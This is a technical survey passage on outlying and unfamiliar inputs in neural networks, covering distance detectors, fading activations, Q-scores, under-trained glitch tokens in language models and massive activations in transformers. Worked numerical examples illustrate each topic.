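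O'Mahony and colleagues then retrained the final layer on a balanced selection from these clusters. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of hair colour and gender rose from 47.8% to 85.5%, while overall accuracy fell from 95.4% to 90.9%. In a similar experiment with birds on misleading backgrounds, accuracy on the worst group rose from 68.4% to 87.8%, and overall accuracy fell by less than a point. Only the final layer changed, so every image kept the same representation in the penultimate layer. A distance detector on that layer would have found as many outlying images as before the retraining, despite the large improvement for the worst group.

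### Telling a data cause from a training cause

To find out why a detector flags certain training images, one can change the training or the data and see whether the detector still flags them. Recording the error on held-out images is also important. If a change to the training leaves fewer outlying images but doesn't lower that error, the result doesn't show that the original training was suboptimal.

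Retraining from other random seeds tests whether the same images stay outlying. If two runs each flag 800 of 8,192 images, chance alone would produce an overlap of about 800²/8,192 = 78. An actual overlap close to that would suggest that the randomness of training decides which images end up outside the clusters. A much larger overlap would show that something about the images matters, but training could still be part of the cause. For example, if every run of the digit network stops at epoch 35, mostly the same images will still be outside the clusters because of what they look like, but there will be a large group of them only because training stopped early.

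Training longer tests whether the original run was too short. If the outlying images join their clusters and the held-out error falls, it was too short. If they join but the error doesn't fall, the network has probably just memorised them, and we still don't know whether their labels were right. If they stay outside, the run may have been long enough, but the learning rate could still be wrong.

One can also change the optimiser or its settings. If this lowers the held-out error with the same data and architecture, the original training was suboptimal by definition. The outlying images were a plausible symptom only if their number also fell, preferably across several settings and seeds. If their number changes but the error doesn't, the setting affects the shape of the clusters but not how well the network generalises. If neither changes, it becomes more likely that the data are the cause,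 although one can never try every setting. The stragglers' turning point still appeared with several optimisers, but not with very large initial weights.

Training pulls an image towards the cluster of whatever label it has, which makes it hard to tell whether a corrected label is right. If a "9" joins the fours after someone relabels it as a 4, that is weak evidence that it is a 4, since a large network might have moved it to the sevens just as readily if it had been labelled a 7. It's better to leave suspicious images out of training and see which cluster they land in. A "9" that lands among the fours may well be mislabelled, but it could also be a real 9 that looks like a 4, so a person has to check. Retraining with the corrected labels then shows whether the wrong labels were raising the held-out error. This test can't resolve ambiguous images, for which no single label is correct.

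To test whether an example is outlying because it is rare, one can add similar examples and retrain the network. But adding pictures of tench under water to the reference set, for example, shortens the neighbour distance for the old ones even if the network hasn't changed. Recomputing the scores with the old network and the larger reference set before retraining measures this effect separately. If retraining reduces the scores further, and the network also does better on new pictures of the same kind, it probably lacked examples of that kind.

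Even that wouldn't rule out the training procedure as a cause. O'Mahony and colleagues made their network much better on its worst group without adding any images, so a different training procedure can sometimes make up for a shortage of examples. If the images stay outlying despite plenty of similar ones, rarity is an unlikely explanation. They may be inherently ambiguous, or the architecture may be unable to represent what distinguishes them. Training a different architecture on the same data would help to tell which.

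## What a network does with inputs whose features it has not learned

Every training image, however odd, affects the weights, so the network can learn features that respond to it. An input from outside the training data has not shaped the weights in this way. If few of the learned features respond to it, its activations shrink from layer to layer until the constants in the final layer, called biases, determine the output. Its representation is then non-discriminative, because the network would give almost the same output for any other input that activates few of its features.

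### A small network, layer by layer

Consider a network with two classes, A and B, where 80% of the training images belong to A. Each input has three numbers. Images of class A look like (1, 0, 0), images of class B look like (0, 1, 0), and the third number is close to zero throughout the training data. The hidden units are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise:

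u₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + 0.1x₃), u₂ = ReLU(2x₂ + 0.1x₃)

h₁ = ReLU(2u₁ − u₂), h₂ = ReLU(2u₂ − u₁)

score of A = h₁ − h₂ + 1.39, score of B = h₂ − h₁

| Input | First layer (u₁, u₂) | Penultimate layer (h₁, h₂) | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical A: (1, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | (4, 0) | 99.99% |
| Typical B: (0, 1, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 4) | 0.13% |
| Unfamiliar: (0.01, 0, 1) | (0.12, 0.10) | (0.14, 0.08) | 82% |

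The unfamiliar input is as long as the other two, but it points in a direction that the first layer's weights hardly respond to. Its representation is 8% as long as a typical image's after the first layer and 4% after the second. The two scores then differ by 1.51, of which 1.39 comes from the bias. With no signal from the input, the bias alone would give A a probability of 80%, which is class A's share of the training data.

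This representation lies about 3.9 from both class means, so a distance detector would also flag it if the clusters were tight.

### The best constant prediction

It's no accident that the bias in this example matches the class shares. Suppose a network had to give the same answer to every input. Its best constant prediction is the answer with the lowest average loss on the training labels:

f* = the constant *f* that minimises (1/N) × the sum over *i* of loss(f, yᵢ)

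For the cross-entropy loss, let q_c be the share of training images in class *c* and p_c the constant probability that the network gives to that class. The average loss is −Σ q_c log p_c. To find the best *p*, compare this with the loss for p = q, using the fact that log *t* is never more than *t* − 1:

loss(p) − loss(q) = −Σ q_c log(p_c/q_c) ≥ −Σ q_c (p_c/q_c − 1) = −(1 − 1) = 0

The two sides are equal only if every p_c equals q_c, so the best constant prediction is the list of class frequencies. In the example, answering "80% A" every time gives an average loss of 0.50, compared with 0.69 for "50% A" and 0.93 for "99% A".

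The best constant prediction depends on the loss. For squared error, it is the average label. For a network that predicts both a value and its uncertainty, it is the average label, with an uncertainty equal to the spread of all the labels.

### Fading signals in trained networks

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that real networks tend to approach the best constant prediction as inputs move further from the training data. They tested image and text networks on eight data sets, using three losses. They measured how unfamiliar a test set was by training a simple classifier to tell its items from the training items. The better this classifier did, the closer the main network's outputs generally were to the best constant. In networks that also predicted their uncertainty, the predicted uncertainty grew, so the outputs weren't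 all shrinking towards zero.

The evidence from text is weaker than the rest. Of the unfamiliar reviews in a collection of Amazon reviews, Kang and colleagues kept only those that the network misclassified. Networks are usually less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone would bring the outputs closer to the class frequencies.

They then tested a digit classifier on rotated digits and a CIFAR-10 network on noisy photographs. For a layer with weights *W* and incoming representation φ, they divided the average of ‖Wφ‖² for the altered images by its average for ordinary ones. In the later layers, this ratio fell as the rotation or noise increased. Much of the drop seems to come from poor alignment, meaning that a smaller share of φ lay in the directions that *W* amplifies most. The same thing happened to the third input in the example.

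To isolate the effect of the biases, the researchers calculated the network's output with the representation at a late layer set to zero. This output closely matched the best constant prediction. An ImageNet network showed the same trends when given sketches and other artistic versions of its classes.

The theoretical analysis concerns idealised ReLU networks. In very deep and wide ones, training drives each layer's weights towards responding to a single direction, so the signal from an input that lacks this direction at any layer shrinks. The analysis gives a less definite result for the bias, which depends only on the labels of the training points closest to the boundary. The bias matches the overall class frequencies only if those points have a similar mix of labels.

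Whether a network's default answer is cautious depends on how it was trained. Kang and colleagues set up a task with a reward of 1 for choosing the correct class, −4 for choosing a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If a network learns to predict these rewards for ten equally common classes, its best constant prediction is −3.5 for each class and 0 for abstaining, so its default is to abstain. Such a network abstained more often as the images became less familiar. An ordinary classifier trained to name the best option almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the best option in its training data.

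### The familiarity hypothesis

If unfamiliar inputs produce weak activations, a detector could find them without recognising anything new in them. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes that detectors based on a classifier's scores work mainly this way. The detector it studies takes the network's highest class score and treats a low value as a sign of a new kind of object. According to the hypothesis, the score is low because familiar features are missing.

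A network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes was tested on all ten. Images from the six training classes activated about ten features above a fixed threshold on average, while images from the four new classes activated about six.

The score is a weighted sum of features, so a low score can be traced to the features that lower it. To identify the features that respond to the main object in a photograph, Dietterich and Guyer used images with the object's outline marked and blurred only the object. If a feature's activation changed, the feature must respond at least partly to the object. They then took the new object with the lowest top score and compared each feature's contribution with its average for known objects. Features that normally respond to the object and raise the class's score accounted for 6.2 points of the shortfall. Another 1.1 came from features that become more active without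 the object and lower the class's score. The remaining object-related features added only 0.2. Across all 857 images of new objects, the first group explained nearly all the variation in the score.

The hypothesis also predicts false alarms for familiar objects that are partly hidden. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the known objects but not the new ones, the detector's AUROC fell from 67% to 54%, barely better than guessing. They also point out that if a photograph shows a familiar object next to a new one, the familiar object raises the score and the detector misses the new one.

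A third prediction was that the highest score would detect new classes better than the Mahalanobis distance. It did on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 88% against 60%, but this test is less convincing because Mahalanobis scores depend heavily on how one prepares the representations. Weak activation can't be the only signal, because the neighbour distance of Sun and colleagues works much better after rescaling every representation to the same length. The pattern of active features must also carry information.

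### Measuring useful features without labels

The familiar features in these experiments came from training with labels. *Measuring Self-Supervised Representation Quality for Downstream Classification using Discriminative Features* (Kalibhat, Narang et al., 2022) looks for similar features in self-supervised networks, which learn from unlabelled images. SimCLR, one self-supervised method, trains a network to represent two altered copies of the same picture similarly. To test such a network, researchers usually freeze it and train a linear classifier on its representations.

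Kalibhat and colleagues rescaled each representation to length 1 and called a feature highly active for an image if its value was more than four standard deviations above the mean of that image's features. They then ranked the features by how many images each was highly active for. Features at the low end responded to peculiarities of a few images, and those at the top to general properties such as colour or texture. Features between the 50th and 95th percentiles, which they called discriminative, often corresponded to something specific to a few classes, such as a zebra's stripes.

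The Q-score of image *i* is the average height of its highly active discriminative features above the mean:

Q_i = (1/n_i) × the sum over those features *j* of (h_ij − μ_i)

where n_i is the number of such features, h_ij the activation of feature *j* and μ_i the mean of all the image's features. Suppose the mean is 0.01 and the standard deviation 0.02, so that a feature must exceed 0.09 to count. An image with two discriminative features at 0.31 and 0.21 has a Q-score of (0.30 + 0.20)/2 = 0.25. If a third feature at 0.11 becomes active, the score drops to 0.20, even though the image now has more discriminative features. And if an image has none at all, the formula gives 0/0. The Q-score therefore measures how strong the useful features are when there are some, which isn't the same as measuring whether any are present.

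Images with low Q-scores were more likely to be misclassified, but the link was modest. For SimCLR, the AUROC for telling correct from incorrect classifications was 73% on ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes, and 65% on the full ImageNet. For some other self-supervised methods, it was only 57% on ImageNet. Kalibhat and colleagues also report an area under the precision-recall curve of 91% for a method called BYOL on ImageNet-100, but a random score would have achieved roughly 81%, because about 81% of the classifications based on BYOL's representations were correct. For a network trained with labels, the AUROC was 54% on ImageNet, so the Q-score would be of little use for the ordinary classifiers discussed so far.

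Kalibhat and colleagues also trained eight self-supervised networks for another 50 epochs, with an extra term that rewarded higher Q-scores for low-scoring images. A second term penalised features that became strong for every image, since the scores could otherwise rise without the network learning anything useful. Accuracy on ImageNet rose in all eight networks, by 0.3 to 3.7 percentage points. The largest gain was BYOL's, from 69.1% to 72.8%.

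Afterwards, the Q-score predicted errors less well. In SimCLR, its AUROC on ImageNet fell from 65% to 60% because the scores had risen for both correctly and incorrectly classified images. So if one network has a higher average Q-score than another, its remaining errors aren't necessarily easier to find.

### High confidence far from the data

Unfamiliar inputs can also make a network highly confident, although those discussed so far have mostly led to weak activations and hesitant answers. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that, under a mild condition on the weights, a ReLU network's confidence in one of the classes approaches 100% when almost any input is multiplied by ever larger numbers.

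A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions and computes its scores by a linear formula in each. If you go far enough in one direction, you enter a region that you never leave. From there on, the scores and the gap between them change in proportion to the distance.

The small network gave the unfamiliar input (0.01, 0, 1) an 82% probability of being in class A. If we multiply the input by 100 to get (1, 0, 100), the penultimate layer becomes (14, 8), the scores differ by 13.4, and the probability of A rises to over 99.999%. The input is as poorly aligned with the weights as before, but it is now large enough to produce a confident prediction anyway.

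Hein and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range and can't be multiplied indefinitely. It is more relevant to a network that receives sensor readings with no upper limit. They also show that radial basis function networks avoid high confidence far from the data. These networks base their scores on closeness to training points, so they give all classes nearly equal probabilities when no training point is near.

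### When the signal fades and when it doesn't

Within the normal range of pixel values, the direction of a change to an image matters more than its size. An adversarial image is one that someone has altered slightly to make a network err. Kang and colleagues found that adversarial digits produced larger activations than ordinary digits in every layer they measured, and outputs further from the best constant prediction. They suggest that the alteration aligns the representation more closely with the weights.

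An unfamiliar input can also resemble a learned feature by accident. When Kang and colleagues blurred photographs of faces, the output of a network that estimates age moved towards its best constant prediction. When they added impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, the activations grew and the network predicted higher ages. Although both changes made the photographs less familiar, they suspect that only the noise resembled a feature the network used, because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

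New classes that look like old ones cause the same problem. A network trained on dogs but not wolves will probably detect most of its dog features in a wolf. In *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, Lang (2024) calls the resulting confident mistakes the "familiarity trap". Even in Dietterich and Guyer's blurring experiment, the new objects with the highest scores activated familiar features more strongly than the average known object did.

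We should therefore expect the signal to fade when an input of ordinary size lacks the learned features, and the network to be highly confident when an input happens to contain them or is extremely large. When the network is confident, the representation may be outlying but still discriminative.

### Weak activations can still be spread out

*Topology of Out-of-Distribution Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (Datta, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) found that the representations of unfamiliar inputs did not form one small clump near zero in the penultimate layers of two ResNet-18 networks, as they would if they all shrank towards zero. The researchers drew random samples of 150 images and treated each image as a separate group. They then raised the distance at which two points count as connected and recorded the distance at which each group merged with another, which they call the group's lifetime.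 A short average lifetime means that most images have close neighbours.

The table gives the 95% range of the average lifetime over 50,000 samples. For the digit network, the foreign images came from EMNIST, which includes handwritten letters. For the CIFAR-10 network, they came from CIFAR-100.

| Network | Training images | Test images | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.00–1.12 | 1.00–1.11 | 1.30–1.46 |
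| CIFAR-10 | 1.45–1.59 | 1.53–1.72 | 2.27–2.46 |

The networks mapped test images almost as close together as training images, but mapped unfamiliar images farther apart. Datta and colleagues conclude that networks simplify unfamiliar inputs poorly.

The number of classes may account for part of the difference. Connecting 150 points into one group takes 149 mergers. If the points form ten tight clusters, one per class, only nine of these mergers have to join different classes. A random sample of 150 CIFAR-100 images contains about 78 classes, so about 77 mergers would have to join different classes even if the network had put each class in its own tight cluster. A fairer comparison would use ten foreign classes.

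The longest lifetimes overlapped much more, and in the digit network they were typically longer for training images than for foreign ones. Datta and colleagues take this as a sign of extreme outliers in the training data. However, the last merger in a sample could just as well bridge the widest gap between two digit classes, and a long lifetime would then reflect good separation.

Short representations can also be widely spaced. For example, the members of each class might lie 4 units from zero and within 0.1 of one another, while foreign images are scattered up to 1 unit from zero. The foreign representations are then much shorter than the familiar ones but further apart than members of the same class. Length affects how much signal reaches the final layer, while spacing shows how tightly training has packed the classes, and one can't infer either from the other.

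### Limited data or poor training?

A network may not have learned an input's features because its training data didn't require them. Dietterich and Guyer tested this on CIFAR-100, with ten classes as known and another ten as new. Adding the remaining 80 classes to the training raised the AUROC for detecting new classes from 76% to 89%, with the same architecture. The features also became more specialised. This suggests that the data had limited the first network's features, but the added classes brought both more images and more labels, so we can't tell from the experiment which of the two mattered. Dietterich and Guyer compare such networks to kittens that Blakemore and Cooper raised in 1970 among only vertical or only horizontal stripes. The kittens were later almost blind to lines in the other direction.

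The Q-score experiment points to training instead. Kalibhat and colleagues raised accuracy by continuing the training with extra terms, using the same architecture and images, and they report continuing it without those terms for comparison. By the definition used here, the original training was therefore suboptimal, at least for representations that a linear classifier would later use. Weak discriminative features were a plausible symptom, since accuracy improved when they were strengthened. But the extra terms may have helped in other ways, and Kalibhat and colleagues claim only an association between these features and accuracy.

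Responses to foreign inputs are a poor guide to the quality of training. If the idealised analysis by Kang and colleagues carries over to real networks, fitting the training data well makes the weights respond to fewer directions, so a thoroughly trained network could respond weakly to more inputs. Training can also change these responses without changing accuracy much. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give low-confidence predictions on noise images, and report that confidence on inputs far from the data fell while test error stayed about the same.

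As with counts of outlying inputs, comparing training images with new images from the same source is more informative. If the new images activate far fewer features, the network has probably learned features that are too specific to its training set, and retraining could show whether the training procedure caused this. If only images from other sources activate few features, even the best training on the original training set might not have helped.

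## Tokens that a language model has barely learned

When an image has an odd representation, it is hard to prove that this is because training never covered its features. Researchers can check this more directly in language models, which process text as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary and store a vector for each token in their weights. If the training text is public, researchers can count how often each token occurs in it and compare that count with the token's vector.

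### How a token can miss its training

A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes, finds the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text, adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the desired size. Developers then fix the vocabulary and train the model, often on different text.

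A string can be common in the tokenizer's sample and almost absent from the model's training text. Willison (2023) describes the token " davidjl" (with a leading space), which probably comes from a Reddit user with 163,477 posts in a forum where people count upwards together. When asked to repeat it, GPT-4 produced "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, traced similar tokens in StarCoder2, a model whose developers published the tokenizer's sample. Several long tokens came from one document that repeated Latin filler text to show how long a variable name can be in Java.

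Byte-pair encoding also leaves fragments of longer tokens in the vocabulary. GPT-2 has the token " TheNitrome" because it was a step towards the username " TheNitromeFan". Once the full username is a token, text that mentions this user no longer produces " TheNitrome".

### What training does to an unused token

A token has an input vector, which the model reads when the token occurs in the text, and an output vector, which determines the token's score as a prediction. For a token *t* with output vector w_t, the score is w_t·h, where *h* is the representation in the last layer before the scores. If p_t is the probability the model gives to *t*, the cross-entropy loss pulls on w_t as follows:

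pull on w_t = (1 − p_t)h if *t* is the correct next token, and −p_t h if it is not

An unused token is never the correct one, so every training step pushes its output vector away from the current *h*. All unused tokens receive similar pushes, so their output vectors end up pointing in similar directions. Land and Bartolo suggest that this shared direction lets the model give all of them very low scores.

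The input vector of an unused token gets no gradient from the loss, but weight decay may still shrink it. A common form of weight decay multiplies the vector by (1 − ηλ) at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. If η is 0.0003 and λ is 0.1, the vector shrinks to about 5% of its initial length after 100,000 steps. Weight decay also shrinks the vectors of common tokens, but gradient updates from the loss counteract this.

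Training affects the vectors of unused tokens differently in different models. Land and Bartolo note that the developers of GPT-NeoX and Pythia applied weight decay only to weights in use at a given step, so unused vectors stayed short but did not approach zero. The first version of OLMo had no weight decay. Some models, including GPT-2, have "tied" vectors, where one vector serves as both input and output, so the pushes on the output side also move the input vector of a token that the model has never read.

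### SolidGoldMagikarp

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) found such tokens by accident while grouping GPT-2's token vectors by similarity. To see what each group had in common, they looked up the token nearest its centre. The same few strings, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "cloneembedreportprint", kept appearing, with no evident connection to the groups.

When asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", ChatGPT output "distribute", and for " TheNitromeFan" it output "182". An older GPT-3 model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions sometimes responded to such requests with text claiming not to have heard, an unrelated word spelled out, or an insult.

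To find more such tokens, Rumbelow and Watkins asked the older model to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. It apparently failed on a few thousand, and they narrowed these to 374 problem tokens by giving them to ChatGPT in lists of 50. They called 133 of the 374 "truly weird" and 241 "merely confused". The "merely confused" tokens were mostly fragments that rarely stand alone, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT completed to "website".

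Sometimes the older model answered with a different anomalous token, as when it was asked for "EStreamFrame" and gave "SpaceEngineers". One would expect this if the two tokens had nearly the same input vector, which would make them hard to tell apart, like the faded representations of unfamiliar images. But OpenAI had not published GPT-3's vectors, so Rumbelow and Watkins could not check.

Further training did not remove the problem. EleutherAI's *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* reports that the odd responses of GPT-3 models were correlated with those of the instruction-following models built from them. One could use the responses to work out which original model an instruction-following model came from.

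### Near the average vector

Many of the anomalous tokens had vectors among the closest to the average of all token vectors. Rumbelow and Watkins had first guessed, wrongly, that these tokens had the shortest vectors. In GPT-J, which uses GPT-2's tokenizer but has separate input and output vectors, " SolidGoldMagikarp" lies 0.063 from the average. According to their follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), the mean distance for GPT-J's tokens is 1.00, about 16 times as far.

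A detector that measures distance to the mean gives such a token a very low score, as it would a representation exactly at a class mean. A detector that measures distance to the nearest neighbours can miss it too. Suppose all ordinary vectors lie at distance 1 from the average, in random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. Two ordinary vectors are then about √2, or 1.41, apart, but a vector at the average is only 1 away from each of them. The follow-up found something like this in real models, where the anomalous tokens were among the nearest neighbours of almost any token.

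The vectors for anomalous tokens are near the average in some models, but in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, they tend to be as far from it as possible. The follow-up suggests that the vectors may have stayed close to their initial values, which differ between models, but it didn't test this. In a separate test, three models were given a few examples of correct repetition and then had to repeat 85 anomalous tokens. All three did worse than on ordinary words, but GPT-2 XL's performance dropped the least.

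Some later detectors make use of the tendency to gather in one place. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes GlitchHunter, which links similar token vectors into a graph and searches it for unusually dense clusters, and GlitchMiner, which searches for tokens that make the model's predictions as uncertain as possible. The tokens may still become outlying deeper in the model. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) summarises work on a third program, GlitchProber, whose developers found that these tokens cause large deviations in the activations of intermediate layers. (The very large activations that many transformers produce at a text's first token are a separate phenomenon.)

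### From suspicious vectors to confirmed tokens

Land and Bartolo turned the search into a procedure that works on any model with public weights and a byte-pair tokenizer:

1. Examine the tokenizer. Convert each token to text and back again. If this gives a different token, ordinary text can never produce the original one. Set these unreachable tokens aside, along with those that contain only part of a character's bytes.
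2. Rank the remaining tokens. If the model has separate input vectors, rank them by length, with the shortest first. If the vectors are tied, rank them by their similarity to tokens that are known to be unused, such as placeholders that developers reserve for later.
3. Test the top 2% by prompting. Three highly repetitive prompts make the token the obvious continuation. If its probability stays below 1% in all of them, count the token as confirmed.

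For the similarity in step 2, average the output vectors of the known unused tokens to get a reference vector *u*, then compute

distance(t) = 1 − (w_t·u) / (‖w_t‖ ‖u‖)

This is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 1 if they are perpendicular. It ignores length, so it works even if unused tokens have long vectors or lie far from the average.

OLMo's developers had counted how often each token occurred in the training text, which allowed a direct check. Tokens with shorter input vectors, or with output vectors closer to the reference, tended to be rarer. The relationship was strong across all counts, from tokens that never occurred to the most common ones.

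Land and Bartolo also ran the prompting test on all 49,575 suitable tokens in OLMo. It confirmed 191, of which 175 were on the shortlist (the top 2% by input length) and 16, or 8%, were not. Only 18% of the 993 tokens on the shortlist passed the test, but this is little evidence against the ranking, because even a perfect ranking would have reached only 19%.

The prompting test isn't a perfect measure of exposure either. Jamba, another language model, outputs its start-of-text marker with a probability of only about one in 100 million, although the marker's vectors show that it was clearly present in training. The marker often appeared in Jamba's training input, but training did not reward the model for predicting it.

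### How many there are

Confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1–1% of the vocabulary. The table gives some of the counts; the shares follow from them.

| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed / tested | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 50,257 | 49 / 999 | 0.10% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 200 / 999 | 0.40% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 10 / 993 | 0.02% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 178 / 993 | 0.35% |
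| Llama 3 70B | 128,256 | 462 / 2,540 | 0.36% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 / 2,966 | 1.6% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 / 5,117 | 1.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 800 / 5,117 | 0.31% |

OLMo's count is 178 here instead of 175 because the count varies slightly with the indicator. Qwen1.5's true count is probably higher, since 83% of the tokens tested were confirmed and more may well lie below the 2% cutoff.

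GPT-NeoX and OLMo use the same tokenizer, which GPT-NeoX's developers built from their model's training text. OLMo was trained on different text and has 18 times as many confirmed barely learned tokens. GPT-J likewise has four times as many as GPT-2 Medium. Land and Bartolo conclude that, apart from vocabulary size, the match between the tokenizer's text and the model's text seems to matter most.

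A more controlled comparison in *MUTANT* (2025) supports this emphasis on the tokenizer. The two models had the same architecture, and their tokenizers were built from the same text and shared the first 90% of their vocabulary. One tokenizer filled the remaining 10% with more pieces of words, and the other with sequences of several words. The model with multi-word tokens had far fewer tokens whose vectors resembled those of deliberately unused tokens.

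Gemma 2B has four times as many confirmed tokens as Gemma 7B, although they share a vocabulary, so the tokenizer isn't the only cause. The smaller model may be worse at copying rare strings. However, larger models don't always have fewer confirmed tokens, since GPT-2 XL has 67 and GPT-2 Medium has 49.

The count would be a terrible way to rank models by quality. It would put GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, ahead of Llama 3 70B. A token that is missing from the training text is also likely to be missing from held-out text from the same source, so it barely affects held-out error. And no learning rate can teach a model about a token that its training text doesn't contain. (Training settings may still matter for rare tokens. Land and Bartolo suspect that the way developers apply weight decay affects how much a model learns about them, but knew of no systematic test in recent language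 models.)

### Rare but not absent

Many fragments do occur in training, only seldom. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LiteToken*, looked for fragments such as " includ" in six widely used tokenizers. For each token, they counted how often it remained in the final split of a large collection of web text (F₁) and how often it had been absorbed into longer tokens (F₂), and computed

ratio = F₁ / (F₁ + F₂)

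If " includ" stands alone 100 times and forms part of " include", " including" and similar tokens 99,900 times, its ratio is 0.1%. Useful pieces such as "re" also have low ratios because they mostly appear within longer tokens, so Sun and colleagues also required a leftover to have predictable neighbours on at least one side. By this definition, 4–10% of the tokens made up of basic Latin characters were leftovers.

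These leftover tokens tend to appear when the text is slightly unusual. For example, a full stop directly before "assembly" can split the word into ".as" and "sembly". Sun and colleagues removed the leftovers from the tokenizers, so the models read the same text as other tokens, without retraining. On ordinary questions, Qwen3-8B's score barely changed, from 0.833 to 0.829. When the researchers altered questions so that leftovers appeared, the score fell by 1.8 points with the original tokenizer and 0.8 with the modified one. Under-training of this kind therefore lowers scores measurably but only slightly, and mostly on unusual text.

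### Newer models and repair

The problem persists in newer models. Willison (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 and R1 mistook the token " Nameeee" for emoji or a mathematical expression. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested every token in ten models, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, by asking each model to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters. The models failed at least one of these tests on between 12% and 19.5% of their tokens.

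These figures don't show that the problem has grown since 2024, because the tests are much easier to fail than Land and Bartolo's. A model may have learned a word well and still miscount its letters. Even on the repetition test alone, Llama 3.1 8B failed on 11,733 tokens, whereas Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 in Llama 3 8B. Their test gave the model many examples to copy and counted only near-total failures. Tang and colleagues didn't check how often the tokens occurred in training, so we can't assume they are all under-trained. Some of the failures must be due to differences in the models' ability, because Llama 3.1 70B failed on 15,878 tokens and the 8B version on 22,026, although both have the same vocabulary.

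Tang and colleagues first tried to repair the tokens by deleting the tokenizer rules that produce them. In Llama 3.1 8B, this fixed 37% of the faulty tokens but broke 10% of the normal ones, and the total number of failures rose. Deleting a rule can break normal tokens because the tokenizer builds some of them from faulty ones. In Qwen3.8, for example, it cannot form the normal token "Infrastructure" without the faulty "rastructure".

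Their final method replaces each faulty token with other tokens that spell the same text, choosing the combination the model handles best. It doesn't change the tokenizer or the model's weights. This fixed 85% of the faulty tokens on average, and 82% of those that had failed the repetition test. When inputs contained faulty tokens, the method raised five models' accuracy on questions, copying and code completion from 45% to 68%.

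Since the weights stayed the same, the models must already have been able to process most of these strings in another form. When asked about "fortawesome", which is a single token, one model described a fort-building game, but it correctly described an icon library when the name contained a space. The model had learned about the library from text that the tokenizer had split differently, but it mishandled the single token.

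## Unusually large activations in transformers

In most large language models, a few neurons have activations hundreds or thousands of times as large as the rest, even on ordinary text. These values can make a model less accurate when it runs on low-precision numbers. They don't reliably indicate bad training, however, because researchers have trained models with and without them that predict text about equally well.

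### Large neurons and large single values

An outlier feature is a neuron with large activations across many inputs, while a massive activation is a single extreme value. Massive activations appear in a few channels and at a few tokens, usually the first token of a text or a delimiter such as a full stop.

We find unusually large activations by comparing neurons with one another, not inputs, so they are not the same as outlying inputs. Suppose one of a layer's 1,000 neurons is at exactly 100 for every input, and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The large neuron adds nothing to the distance between two inputs, so a detector based on plain distance flags the same inputs with or without it. But it makes all the representations point in nearly the same direction. The typical cosine between two of them is 100²/(100² + 999) = 0.91.

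A massive activation makes the first token's representation very different from those of later tokens, but this depends little on which token comes first. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, placed each vocabulary token at the start of a text in seven models. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of the tokens produced massive activations there, but they rarely did so in later positions. The affected representations also pointed in almost the same direction, so a first token with a massive activation is quite typical of first tokens.

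### Measuring outlier features

He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, measure how unevenly a layer's activity is distributed over its neurons. For each neuron *j*, they take the root mean square of its activations over all inputs and tokens, s_j, and compute

kurtosis = (the mean of s_j⁴ over the neurons) / (the mean of s_j² over the neurons)²

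If all 1,000 neurons have the same s_j, the kurtosis is 1. If one neuron has s_j = 100 and the rest have s_j = 1, the mean fourth power is about 100,001 and the mean square is 10.999, so the kurtosis is 100,001/10.999² ≈ 827. The maximum kurtosis is the number of neurons, here 1,000.

The kurtosis measures how concentrated the activity is, not how many outlier features there are. It falls to about 454 when two neurons, rather than one, are at 100. Massive activations can also raise it, because a single token can give a neuron a large root mean square. A neuron at 10,000 for one token and at 1 for the other 511 has a root mean square of 442.

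In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) define kurtosis differently from He and colleagues, so the two sets of figures can't be compared. Kaul, Ma and colleagues compute it separately for each token, after subtracting the mean of that token's activations, and it is about 3 when the activations follow a bell curve.

Both groups report a language model's error as perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average cross-entropy loss per token, so lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens.

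### How a massive activation forms

A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, and each block adds to it. Attention blocks add information from other tokens, and feed-forward blocks process each token on its own. In Llama 2 7B, a language model with 64 blocks, the fourth block adds extreme values to certain entries, or channels, of a few tokens' vectors, and the 62nd block cancels them. Sun and colleagues found that the blocks in between typically add 100 to 1,000 times less to those channels, so the extreme values persist.

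The fourth block strongly amplifies one direction. It multiplies two weighted sums of its input, so doubling the input's component in that direction roughly quadruples the output. The first token reliably has a large component in that direction. Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so the first token attends only to itself, and the attention blocks transform it the same way in every text. Delimiters behave similarly because in many early attention heads they also attend mostly to themselves.

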